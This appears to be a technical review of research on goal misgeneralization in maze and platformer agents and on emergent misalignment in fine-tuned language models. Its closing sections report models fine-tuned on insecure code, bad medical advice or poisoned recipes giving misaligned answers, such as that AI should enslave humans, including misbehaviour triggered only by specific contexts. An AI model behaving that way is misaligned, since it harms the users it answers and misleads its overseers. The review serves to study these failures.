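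Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether such agents could ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Their analysis suggests that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. Information bottleneck theory is consistent with this, but it would be equally consistent with a network that kept information about the coin and discarded information about the end of the level.

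Small changes to the training levels can affect the outcome. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Mazes needed more variety, since an agent trained with cheese in a region around one corner kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large.

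### Simplicity as an explanation

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier because it uses simpler features or features that the network's inductive bias favours, or because it is denser, meaning the agent achieves it more often. Running right doesn't require finding a coin, so this is a plausible explanation for why an agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. But they didn't measure the simplicity of either goal, so the explanation is post hoc. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the concept of goal misgeneralization does not predict which goal training will produce.

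The other experiments suggest that a compression theory would have to predict more than one proxy for a single agent. The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward, and both are built on a shared network. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The same training had therefore produced two proxies, "move right" and "reach the wall". If each is the simplest available, then simplicity depends on whether the network has to output a move or a value.

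In a second experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, but neither colour nor shape is obviously shorter to describe. In a third, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys because it collected them more often than it opened chests, an explanation based on density rather than simplicity.

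A trained agent's behaviour can also fall between two goals. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small world where it could also pick up shields against monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, but it also collected some apples. This behaviour was partway between always preferring shields and pursuing the intended goal.

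Langosco and colleagues use a measure close to description length to decide whether an agent is pursuing any goal. They compare the probability of the agent's path under a mixture of goal-seeking policies with its probability under a mixture of fixed reactions to what is in front of it. For hand-made paths to the wrong place in a grid, the negative log probability, which is a code length, was 14.1 under the first mixture and 30 under the second. For mostly random wandering, the figures were 72 and 69. Because the comparison requires observed behaviour, it can help identify a goal the agent already has but can't predict which goal it will learn.

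### Training on worst-case regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved in their first theorem that a proxy can survive training when counterexamples are rare. They also proved that training to minimize the maximum regret rules this out. Regret is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward a policy earns. When 1% of mazes have the cheese away from the corner, a corner-seeking mouse has an average regret of at most 0.01, but its regret in one of those mazes can be as high as 1, so an adversary who chooses mazes to maximize regret would choose those.

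Some policy is optimal in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.05 of that minimum therefore has regret of at most 0.05 on any distribution of mazes, including the one it meets after training. This guarantee doesn't depend on inductive bias, but it covers only mazes that the adversary could have chosen.

In their experiments, ordinary training produced corner-seeking mice until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in a version of the keys-and-chests task, but only 1% when the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. The theorem doesn't explain this difference, since it only shows that misgeneralization is possible. Training for much longer made agents only slightly more robust in the dish task. This fits poorly with a description-length theory, which predicts that counterexamples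 add up over training until the proxy is no longer worth keeping.

The regret-based methods stored mazes where the agent's estimated regret was high and trained it on them repeatedly. In the corner task, all of them produced cheese-seeking mice when 1% of the mazes distinguished the goals, and some did so with fewer. The most advanced method also made random edits to stored mazes and used the true best return for each. It worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing mazes tested, down to 0.001%.

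A more realistic method estimated the best return in each maze from the highest score the agent had achieved there. This estimate made the editing method do worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. High scores are hard to reach by chance when chests are scarce, so the method underestimated regret in the mazes that distinguish the goals. If no training maze distinguishes them, the adversary has nothing to select unless its edits can create one.

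### A formula for trading regret against complexity

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) expresses the appeal to simplicity mathematically. It replaces loss with regret in the free-energy formula for supervised learning, in which a Bayesian learner trades loss against the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of model complexity.

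1. A Bayesian learner needs probabilities, but an agent receives rewards. Elliott and colleagues use a principle from control theory that makes probability proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$, and they take regret as the cost.
2. Each observation is a trajectory, meaning one complete run through a maze. After $n$ trajectories, the learner gives a policy with weights $w$ a probability proportional to $e^{-nG_n(w)}$ times its prior probability, where $G_n(w)$ is its estimated average regret. Since earlier versions of the agent produced most of the trajectories, the estimate counts each one according to how likely the policy $w$ was to produce it.
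3. Adding up this probability over all the weight settings near a solution, and taking the negative logarithm, gives the solution's free energy. For large $n$ it is approximately

$$F_n = nG_n(w) + \lambda(w)\log n$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC. The learner favours the solution with the lower free energy.

4. Suppose a simple policy has more regret than a complex one by $\delta G$, and the complex one has a higher LLC by $\delta\lambda$. Their free energies are equal when

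$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

Below $n^*$ trajectories the learner prefers the simple policy, and above $n^*$ it prefers the complex one.

For example, if the LLCs differ by 200 and the regrets by 0.02, the ratio is 10,000 and $n^*$ is about 117,000. The regrets would differ by 0.02 if 4% of mazes distinguished the goals and the proxy lost half a point in each. Halving the share of those mazes raises $n^*$ to about 248,000. If an adversary selects only mazes that distinguish the goals, the regret gap becomes 0.5 and $n^*$ falls to about 3,200, so the formula may also explain why training on high-regret mazes works.

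The theorem assumes that no trajectory can get more reward than the best policy gets on average from the same starting point. This is true when actions have no random effects, as in these mazes. For suboptimal solutions, including any proxy with some regret, the theorem also requires the variance of the regret estimates to meet a condition, which researchers have to check case by case.

### Three phases in the cheese maze

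Elliott and colleagues derived the predictions that regret should fall in sudden steps when agents are trained by gradient descent, and that the LLC should rise at each step. They tested these on a simplified cheese maze, an 11-by-11 grid with no inner walls. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and placed uniformly at random in the rest. Each extra move to reach the cheese reduced the reward by 2%.

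The table shows the mean LLC estimates over 25 training runs. The paper doesn't list the regrets, but the grid is small enough to calculate them from each phase's rule.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability everywhere | 28 | 0.51 |
| 2b | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 0.37 |
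| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 0 |

Both predictions held. At each transition, regret dropped quickly and the LLC estimate rose quickly. In one run, the mouse sought the corner after 2,000 gradient steps, but further training made it seek the cheese.

The theory did not predict which proxies would appear. Elliott and colleagues identified the phases by looking at many training runs, and measured each policy's LLC on networks that had already learned it. No one could have predicted from the formula alone that the first stable policy would be to move up or left at random.

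The LLC estimates also need some care. Elliott and colleagues calculated them by disturbing the trained weights, measuring the average rise in regret and multiplying it by 1,000. An estimate of 329 means that the disturbed networks lost 0.33 of their return on average, almost as much as the entire regret of phase 2b. That is a large disturbance for a measure that should describe a solution's immediate neighbourhood. A bad policy also has less return left to lose, so the estimate can't exceed about 350 in phase 1 but could reach about 860 in phase 3. This difference in limits may explain part of the rise in the estimates from phase 1 to phase 3, but not all of it, because the phase 1 estimate was far below its limit.

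The LLC estimates also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 85 in phase 3. They fell gradually during that phase while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. The LLC is a property of a particular set of weights, so a goal doesn't have a single LLC.

### Whether the threshold predicts the timing

With the values in the table, the formula predicts a direct switch from phase 1 to phase 3 at about 5,000 trajectories. Phase 2b is never preferred, because phase 3 overtakes it at about 4,600 trajectories and it doesn't overtake phase 1 until about 6,100. Yet Elliott and colleagues chose this setting because it had the largest share of runs with two transitions. The discrepancy is within the uncertainty of the estimates, since phase 2b would be preferred for a while if its LLC were below about 110.

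The timescale is a much bigger problem. Each gradient step used 9,600 trajectories, so the formula puts the switch to phase 3 within the first step. In the run described above, the mouse was still seeking the corner after 2,000 steps, or 19 million trajectories. Errors in the LLC can't account for this. The LLC is at most half the number of weights, which is about 200,000 for this network, and even a difference that large would put $n^*$ at only about 420 steps.

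One reason is that reward has no natural unit. In supervised learning, loss and complexity are both code lengths, so it makes sense to add them. If the designers made the cheese worth 10 points instead of 1, every policy would keep its rank, but the regret gap would be ten times as large. In the earlier example, $n^*$ would fall from 117,000 to about 9,100. The general theorem multiplies regret by a constant, which the threshold formula sets to 1. Matching the observed timing would require a constant below about 1/2,000, and a constant chosen for that purpose would be fitted to the result.

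The paper has an appendix on predicting transitions, but it uses neither the LLC nor $n^*$. Elliott and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula to the number of gradient steps before the switch from phase 1 to phase 2b:

$$-180.2 + 687.9\,\alpha + 15.1\,h$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of episodes with the cheese placed at random, and $h$ measures how far ahead the agent values reward. The formula fits very closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.993 and errors of at most 9.1%. However, its three coefficients were fitted to the same transitions it describes, and those transitions came from at most twelve combinations of $\alpha$ and $h$.

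The fitted effect of $\alpha$ is evidence against the theory. Elliott and colleagues argue that a larger $\alpha$ gives the agent more incentive to leave phase 1. By the same calculation as in the table, raising $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.7 increases the regret gap between phases 1 and 2b from about 0.12 to 0.15. If the LLCs stay the same, $n^*$ should fall by about a quarter. In the fitted formula, the same change instead delays the switch by about a quarter, from 850 steps to 1,056. The effect of $h$ is in the expected direction. Agents that discount future reward more steeply have more to gain from a shorter route, and they leave phase 1 sooner.

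### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The theorem is about an ideal Bayesian learner, so these mismatches don't refute it. Elliott and colleagues call the relation between that learner and gradient descent an open problem, and they use the theory only to make qualitative predictions. To relate gradient descent to the ideal learner, they count each trajectory sampled so far as one observation.

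This count probably doesn't mean the same thing for both learners. A Bayesian learner compares all regions of weight space at once and can move its probability from one to another, however far apart they are. Gradient descent has to move between regions through a series of small changes to the weights. Halving its learning rate would roughly double the number of trajectories it needs, but would leave $n^*$ unchanged.

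The theorem also may not apply to the plateaus. It compares local minima, where no small change reduces regret. In phase 1, a mouse in the top row still tries to move up into the wall half the time, so a slight shift towards moving left there would increase its reward. The network may have stayed in phase 1 because the gradient was small, in which case the optimizer would explain the plateau, rather than a preference for simplicity.

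The claim that complexity rises as regret falls comes close to the third of the four grades set out earlier. Elliott and colleagues derived it from the theory and then confirmed it, but they tested it in only one small environment and made no numerical forecast. The claim is a prediction about how complex a policy will be at each stage. The theory is still in the first grade as an account of why agents learn particular wrong goals, and Elliott and colleagues say only that goal misgeneralization is "arguably" an example of the trade-off.

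### When both goals earn the same reward

If the cheese is always in the corner, seeking the corner and seeking the cheese both have zero regret, so there is no threshold. As with equal losses, the policy with the lower LLC should be more probable under the posterior at any $n$ large enough for the formula to apply. With 1,000 trajectories and an LLC difference of 10, it is more probable by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

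This is the theory's clearest prediction about goals. Agents trained with the cheese always in the corner do learn to seek the corner, which fits the prediction if corner-seeking has a lower LLC than cheese-seeking. But the reported LLCs, 126 for corner-seeking and 329 for cheese-seeking, can't establish that it does, because they come from training in which 60% of episodes placed the cheese at random. When the cheese is always in the corner, weights that matter only when it is elsewhere stop affecting regret. A cheese-seeking network's LLC would therefore be lower than 329, by an unknown amount, and might be no higher than a corner-seeking network's.

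Researchers could test the prediction with networks they can already train. They could train some mice to seek the cheese and others to seek the corner, then estimate the LLC of both on mazes with the cheese in the corner. They would use those estimates to predict which goal new mice will learn when trained only on such mazes. Repeating this with other pairs of goals, such as the dish and the cheese or colour and shape, would show whether a lower LLC identifies the learned goal or just happens to coincide with seeking the corner.

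## Predicting an agent's goals from its training history

Researchers can also predict goals without measuring compression. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes and used a description of each agent's training to predict which objects it would later pursue.

Each maze was an 8-by-8 grid with one goal object, which had a colour (red, blue or black) and a shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring). The agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other move. If the object was always a red cross, "go to red things" and "go to crosses" earned the same reward in training, as going to the cheese and going to the corner can.

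Brown and Young trained twelve agents on one object each, then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which gave 96 more. They trained another 190 agents in mazes that could also contain a distractor, an object that gave no reward. The tests used 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that had never belonged to a goal. They tested each of the 298 agents on all 276 possible pairs of these objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first, if either.

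Nothing in the training forces an agent to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects. To test whether the agents did, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess player's rating, where a larger difference in scores implies a more lopsided choice. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted the favourite in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This shows that the agents' preferences were coherent. The figure doesn't measure how well training history predicts those preferences, because the scores were fitted to the same agent's choices.

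### What the agents came to value

Shape generally mattered more than colour. The cross had the strongest effect of any feature and black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. But the relative strength of shape and colour depended on which were paired. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

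Goals learned early in training persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though neither feature was rewarded in the second stage.

An existing value could also interfere with learning a new one. When an agent had already learned to seek a red object of another shape, training it on a red cross strengthened its preference for red, but its preference for crosses ended up much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross. Some agents' rewards didn't dip when the goal changed, because the agents were already seeking a feature of the new goal. Reversing the order of two goals could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably if the goals shared a feature. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had no features in common.

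Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". If an animal has learned that a tone predicts food, it learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone, because the food no longer surprises it.

### Simulating how values form

Brown and Young's forecasting method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million weights with ten hidden numbers and simulates how training changes them.

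1. Describe each object by a list $\phi$ of ten zeros and ones, one for each of four colours and six shapes.
2. Describe the agent by ten numbers $w$, called latents.
3. Use a ten-by-ten salience matrix $S$ to turn the latents into values. An object's value is $v = \phi \cdot Sw$, and reaching no object has a value of zero. The probability that the agent reaches object $a$ before object $b$ is

$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{1 + e^{v_a} + e^{v_b}}$$

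4. Simulate the first stage by changing $w$ in 100 small steps, each of which makes the agent more likely to reach the goal. A bonus for uncertainty, with weight $\tau$, keeps this probability below 1.
5. Start the second stage from the latents that the first stage produced, and repeat.

The matrix, $\tau$ and the latents' common starting value are the same for every agent. Together they contain 57 adjustable numbers, which Brown and Young fitted to the agents' observed choices.

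Without a distractor, every step in a stage moves $w$ in the same direction, and the movement stops when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. If $w_0$ is the position at the start of the stage, the end point is

$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi\cdot Sw_0}{\|S^{\top}\phi\|^2}\,S^{\top}\phi$$

The latents that give the new goal a value of $1/\tau$ form a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a line on a sheet of paper. The formula projects $w$ onto that hyperplane, which means moving $w$ to the nearest point on it. Early values persist because the projection changes $w$ only as much as needed to reach the hyperplane.

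An example with two features, red and cross, shows how blocking arises. Suppose red has a salience of 1, cross has a salience of 2, and the two are not linked. Suppose also that the latents start at zero and $1/\tau$ is 1.5. A red patch has only the red feature, a white cross has only the cross feature, and a red cross has both. Training on the red cross moves the latents in the direction (1, 2) until they reach (0.3, 0.6). Multiplying each latent by its salience gives red a value of 0.3 and cross a value of 1.2, which add up to the required 1.5.

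| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Chooses the white cross over the red patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.3 | 1.2 | 71% |
| Red patch, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 18% |
| Red cross, then red patch | 1.5 | 1.2 | 43% |

(The percentages leave out mazes where the agent reaches neither object.)

In the second row, the red cross is already worth 1.5 when the second stage begins, so nothing changes and the agent never learns to value crosses. In the third row, the agent learns to value crosses first, and learning about the patch later doesn't reduce that value. If the two goals had been the red patch and the white cross, both features would have ended at 1.5 in either order.

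The fitted matrix also reproduces the reversal between the red cross and the red diamond. With the latents starting at zero for simplicity, it gives cross about twice the value of red after training on a red cross (0.97 against 0.47), but gives red a higher value than diamond after training on a red diamond (0.80 against 0.63). The fit included these agents, so this is a check on the fit, not a forecast.

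### How accurate the forecasts are

Brown and Young scored each forecast by its divergence from the observed choices. They compared the full model with versions that each left something out. In the first test, they fitted the model to three quarters of the training histories and scored it on the rest. In the second, they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage and scored it on agents trained in two.

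| Version | Held-out histories | One stage to two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| No links between features, but separate values for combinations | 0.164 | 0.201 |
| No links between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Gives all three outcomes equal chances | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Lower values are better. The large gap between the full model and the version that uses only the last stage is good evidence that earlier training matters. The second test is more impressive because the full model was fitted without any examples of an agent changing goals. A model fitted without distractors also did well on agents trained with them.

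When Brown and Young fitted the model to all the agents, it correctly predicted the favourite in 87.7% of pairs. After they removed the "neither" outcome and rescaled the other two, the figure was 79.0%. Rescaling can't change which of two objects is the favourite, so the two figures must count different pairs. The second probably includes more pairs where the agent seldom reached either object. It is also the better figure to compare with the 89.7% for scores taken from an agent's own choices, because those scores also ignore the "neither" outcome. An agent's training history therefore helps predict its favourite, but clearly less than watching the agent does.

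On held-out histories, the version that ignores order did almost as well as the full model, with a loss about 1% higher. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for a fairly small part of the variation, and that their model may not capture them fully. The choice of goals probably helped make that part small, since the order effects appeared in agents trained on two different goals with a feature in common, and only 40 of the 108 agents trained without distractors had such goals. Ignoring order made more difference in the test on two-stage agents, where it raised the loss by 9%.

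### Whether salience is a cost in bits

Latent policy gradients can be rewritten as a compression theory. Suppose a code describes the new latents using a bell curve centred on the old ones. The code length then grows with the squared distance between them. Projection picks the nearest point, so it also picks the shortest description of the change. A salient feature is one that can be given value with a short description. In the example, giving red alone a value of 1.5 requires a squared distance of 2.25, giving the whole value to cross requires 0.56, and the mixture that training finds requires 0.45.

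This only restates the model, because each feature's complexity is inferred from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A compression theory would have to measure complexity independently, for example by how hard each feature is to compute. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured this for image classifiers in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. They looked for the smallest network of a given type that could memorize the labels when a single feature determined them. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while orientation needed more than 273,000.

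They then trained networks on images where all four features predicted the label perfectly. Three different architectures relied mainly on colour, and the networks' order of preference closely matched the ranking of features by the number of parameters each required. This is decent evidence that description length explains salience, although the number of parameters is a crude measure of code length.

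But the ranking is the opposite of the one in the mazes, where shape usually beat colour, so assigning a fixed complexity to each feature can't explain both results. Complexity might still explain them if someone measured it for the maze images and the agent's own network. Finding a black object among black walls, for instance, takes more than detecting black. Brown and Young did not make this measurement, so their salience matrix may reflect a peculiarity of one architecture. They attribute the preference for shape to their use of a convolutional network.

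### Whether fit and simplicity can account for order

A theory that adds up fit and simplicity over all the training data makes the same prediction whatever order the data came in. Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, point this out for their own measure of a dataset's complexity, the lowest achievable sum of loss and program length. *Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble* (2024) shows that Bayesian learning has the same property, because it multiplies the evidence from each task and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. In the two-feature example, the simplest latents that give both the red patch and the red cross a value of 1.5 assign zero to cross. An order-free theory would predict that result for both training orders, but the simulation produces it for only one.

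A compression theory can account for the order of training by measuring each new solution relative to the previous one. Achille and colleagues define the distance from one task to another as roughly the length of the shortest program that turns a solution of the first into a solution of the second. If an agent already seeks red, the shortest program that makes it solve the red-cross mazes leaves it seeking red, so this theory predicts blocking. Order matters because the agent keeps only one solution from the first stage, whereas a Bayesian learner keeps track of all of them.

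A short description of the change doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Achille and colleagues cite networks that were trained first on slightly blurred images and then could not fully adapt to sharp ones, although the two tasks are nearly identical. Each step of gradient descent starts from the weights the previous step produced, so training on batch A first changes the gradient for batch B. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) derives the size of this change, which depends on both batches.

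A forecaster may therefore need a rule that follows training stage by stage. The forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* contrasts such a rule with a "closed form" bias, which lets someone judge which of two finished solutions is more likely. Latent policy gradients are a stage-by-stage rule. Which kind of rule a forecaster needs also matters for arguments about scheming.

It isn't clear how strongly training order affects larger systems. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) reports that early training on randomly labelled images did lasting harm to small image classifiers but almost none to sufficiently wide ones. Language models with up to a billion weights still ended with a higher loss on English text if they had first trained on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. Harwani and Zheng had increased the training data along with the size of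 the models, so the larger ones had little spare capacity. These experiments measured performance, and order could affect goals differently.

### From mazes to other agents

Brown and Young used one architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. They trained only one agent per history, though they argue that having many similar histories partly makes up for this.

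Repeated training runs can matter a great deal because agents that differ only in their random seed can generalize differently. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze from the yellow-gem experiment, using a different network. Most agents trained on a yellow line again chose a yellow gem over a red line. When the line was green, many chose the line, while others trained in the same way still chose the gem. Screens make yellow by mixing red and green light, and the evidence suggests that each agent learned to detect the goal mainly through one of these two channels. Which channel an agent used depended on the random seed. A forecaster who listed only "yellow" and "line" as candidate features would have missed the separate colour channels.

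The salience matrix is a larger obstacle. Brown and Young fitted it to agents' choices between the test objects, and their cross-validation held out training histories but not test objects. Every forecast therefore concerns choices that other agents had already made in the data used to fit the matrix.

Within those limits, the forecasts for held-out histories come close to the third of the four grades set out earlier. The method fixes the candidate features, computes choice frequencies from the training history alone, and does well on agents left out of the fit. That is better than the second-grade correlation found with GPT-2. The transfer from one stage to two is a step towards the fourth grade, but the network, mazes and test objects stayed the same. Forecasts for a different network or task would need a new salience matrix, and so far the only way to get one is to train many agents and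 observe what they choose out of distribution.

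## Why narrow fine-tuning can make a language model broadly misaligned

Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a small dataset for a particular purpose. Such a dataset covers few situations, so it is compatible with many ways of behaving elsewhere. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

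Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful dataset, such as insecure code. It largely disappeared when the training code was secure, or when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. The model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers selected because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was only about 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

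Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization because the harm in emergent misalignment is diffuse and serves no particular goal. Both pose much the same prediction problem, though. Misbehaving everywhere and misbehaving only in code both fit the fine-tuning data, and a theory of inductive bias should predict which the model will learn.

### The expert survey

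Before publishing, the researchers ran a pre-registered survey (one whose design is fixed in advance) to test whether their colleagues could have predicted the result. The survey listed many possible experimental outcomes, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to the announcement quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

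The survey collected ratings of surprise, which are weaker evidence than numerical forecasts, and Owain Evans, one of the researchers, calls it "a little survey". He also says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that he knows of no theoretical model or argument that had predicted this kind of generalization. The survey still helps guard against hindsight bias, because once the result is known, it is easy to say that "be evil" is a simpler rule than "be evil only when writing code".

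### Forcing a narrow solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, tried to measure that difference. They fine-tuned models on ordinary questions with subtly harmful answers instead of on code, and every model, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, became broadly misaligned. In an early round of experiments, a model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

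To make a comparison they needed a model that had learned only the medical part. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't produce one. The model still became broadly misaligned when just a sixth of the data was bad, and with a smaller share it hardly learned the bad medical advice either. So they added a penalty to the training objective:

$$\text{loss on bad medical advice} + \gamma\, D_{\text{other}}$$

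Here $D_{\text{other}}$ is the divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on other subjects, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the penalty, which went as high as a million. The penalty worked, and they then compared general and narrow solutions in three set-ups. One was a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the activations of one layer. The other two were adapters (small sets of extra weights) with different capacities.

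| | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers to medical questions | about 60% | up to 65% |
| Misaligned answers to general questions | about 40% | 0% |
| Training loss, each scaled to its best size | lower | higher |
| Parameter norm at which the loss is lowest | smaller | typically larger |
| Rise in loss when noise disturbs the weights | slower | faster |
| After further training without the penalty | not applicable | becomes the general solution |

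The general solution did better on all three measures in every set-up, with occasional exceptions on best size. When Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty and kept training, both the steering vector and the adapters drifted back to general misalignment.

Part of this result is built into the comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes only the loss on the medical data, while the penalized version also has to keep other answers unchanged, so we should expect it to end up with a somewhat higher loss. The drift back then follows, because gradient descent moves towards lower loss once the penalty is removed. The higher loss is still informative, because a model that gave the same medical answers as the general one and behaved well elsewhere would have had exactly the same training loss, and the penalized training didn't reach it.

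A model that gives bad answers only to medical questions may fit the training data less well than one that gives bad answers to everything, because only the narrow model has to detect medical questions, and it does so imperfectly. Suppose it misses one question in a hundred, and in those cases gives each training answer a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.5. Each miss adds about 9 bits to the encoded length of the training data, or 0.09 bits per question on average.

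### Description length relative to a pretrained model

The simplicity explanation of emergent misalignment can be set out in premises.

1. The fine-tuning data contain only bad answers to medical questions, so "behave badly" and "behave badly only on medical questions" fit them equally well.
2. The model already has a concept of bad behaviour, so a short description is enough to turn it on.
3. The narrow rule needs the same concept plus a condition, so its description is longer.
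4. Fine-tuning favours the solution with the shorter description.
5. The model therefore learns to behave badly in general.

Premise 2 would make no sense for a network with random weights, in which "behave badly" would take an enormous number of bits to specify. The argument needs a description length relative to a pretrained model. Suppose that sender and receiver both have the starting model $M_0$, and the sender has to convey only a change $\Delta$ to its weights. The description length of a behaviour $g$ is then the length of the shortest change that produces it:

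$$L(g\,|\,M_0) = \min_{\Delta}\,\{\,\ell(\Delta) : M_0 + \Delta \text{ behaves as } g\,\}$$

The code for changes, $\ell$, still has to come from somewhere. One option is the variational code described earlier, with a bell curve of width $\sigma$ centred on no change at all. If the change consists of $d$ numbers and the loss tolerates an error of about $s$ in each, with $s$ much smaller than $\sigma$, the length in bits is roughly

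$$\ell(\Delta) \approx \frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2 \ln 2} + d\log_2\frac{\sigma}{s} + \text{constant}$$

The first term grows with the parameter norm, and the second shrinks as the solution becomes more robust to noise. Soligo and colleagues measured both norm and robustness, so their results can be read as evidence about code length. For example, a steering vector for their 14-billion-weight model has 5,120 numbers. If the general solution has a squared norm of $5{,}120\,\sigma^2$, its first term is about 3,700 bits. For a narrow solution with 1.5 times the norm, the first term would be about 8,300 bits. If the narrow solution also tolerated only half as much noise, its second term would be 5,120 bits larger than the general solution's.

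The noise test fits this formula imperfectly. $s$ is an absolute error, but the noise appears to have been scaled to each solution's size, so the larger solution received more of it. Premise 1 is also false for the solutions actually found, because the loss difference means that the general one fits the data better. Simplicity may be why a good general solution was easier to find, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of simplicity from that of better fit.

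A code that describes changes in the model's answers, instead of changes in its weights, might well make the narrow solution shorter than the general one. The general solution diverged from the original model's answers about twice as much as the narrow one did, on both medical and general questions.

### Why the prediction depends on pretraining

If description length is relative to $M_0$, two models can learn different things from identical fine-tuning data. According to Evans, a generally bad assistant resembles characters in the pre-training text, while one who is malicious about Python and good about everything else is "a very weird personality". If a model gives the first a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and the second 1 in a million, the best codes for them are about 10 and 20 bits long. Pre-training on enough stories about kindly people who write sabotaged code could make the second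 code the shorter one.

There is some evidence for this dependence. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned base models, which have had no training as chat assistants, on insecure code. The models then gave misaligned answers 58% of the time when the format labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", but only 5.6% of the time when it labelled them "User_1" and "User_2". Presumably the labels mattered because of what the models had already learned about assistants. The exact rates aren't very reliable, because the base models answered everything in code, which makes it hard to separate insecure code from broader misalignment. Soligo and colleagues also found that, for a given norm, the general solution affected predictions of pre-training text more than the narrow one did.

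A forecaster cannot tell from either result how many bits a concept will take. Soligo and colleagues list their lack of pre-training experiments as a limitation. The direct test would be to change the pre-training text, use the new model to predict which behaviour now takes fewer bits to describe, and then fine-tune that model to check the prediction.

### Models that misbehave only in some contexts

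Models can learn to misbehave only in certain contexts, even under quite ordinary conditions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

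They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4%. The rate was 25% when an instruction asked for the answer as a Python string.

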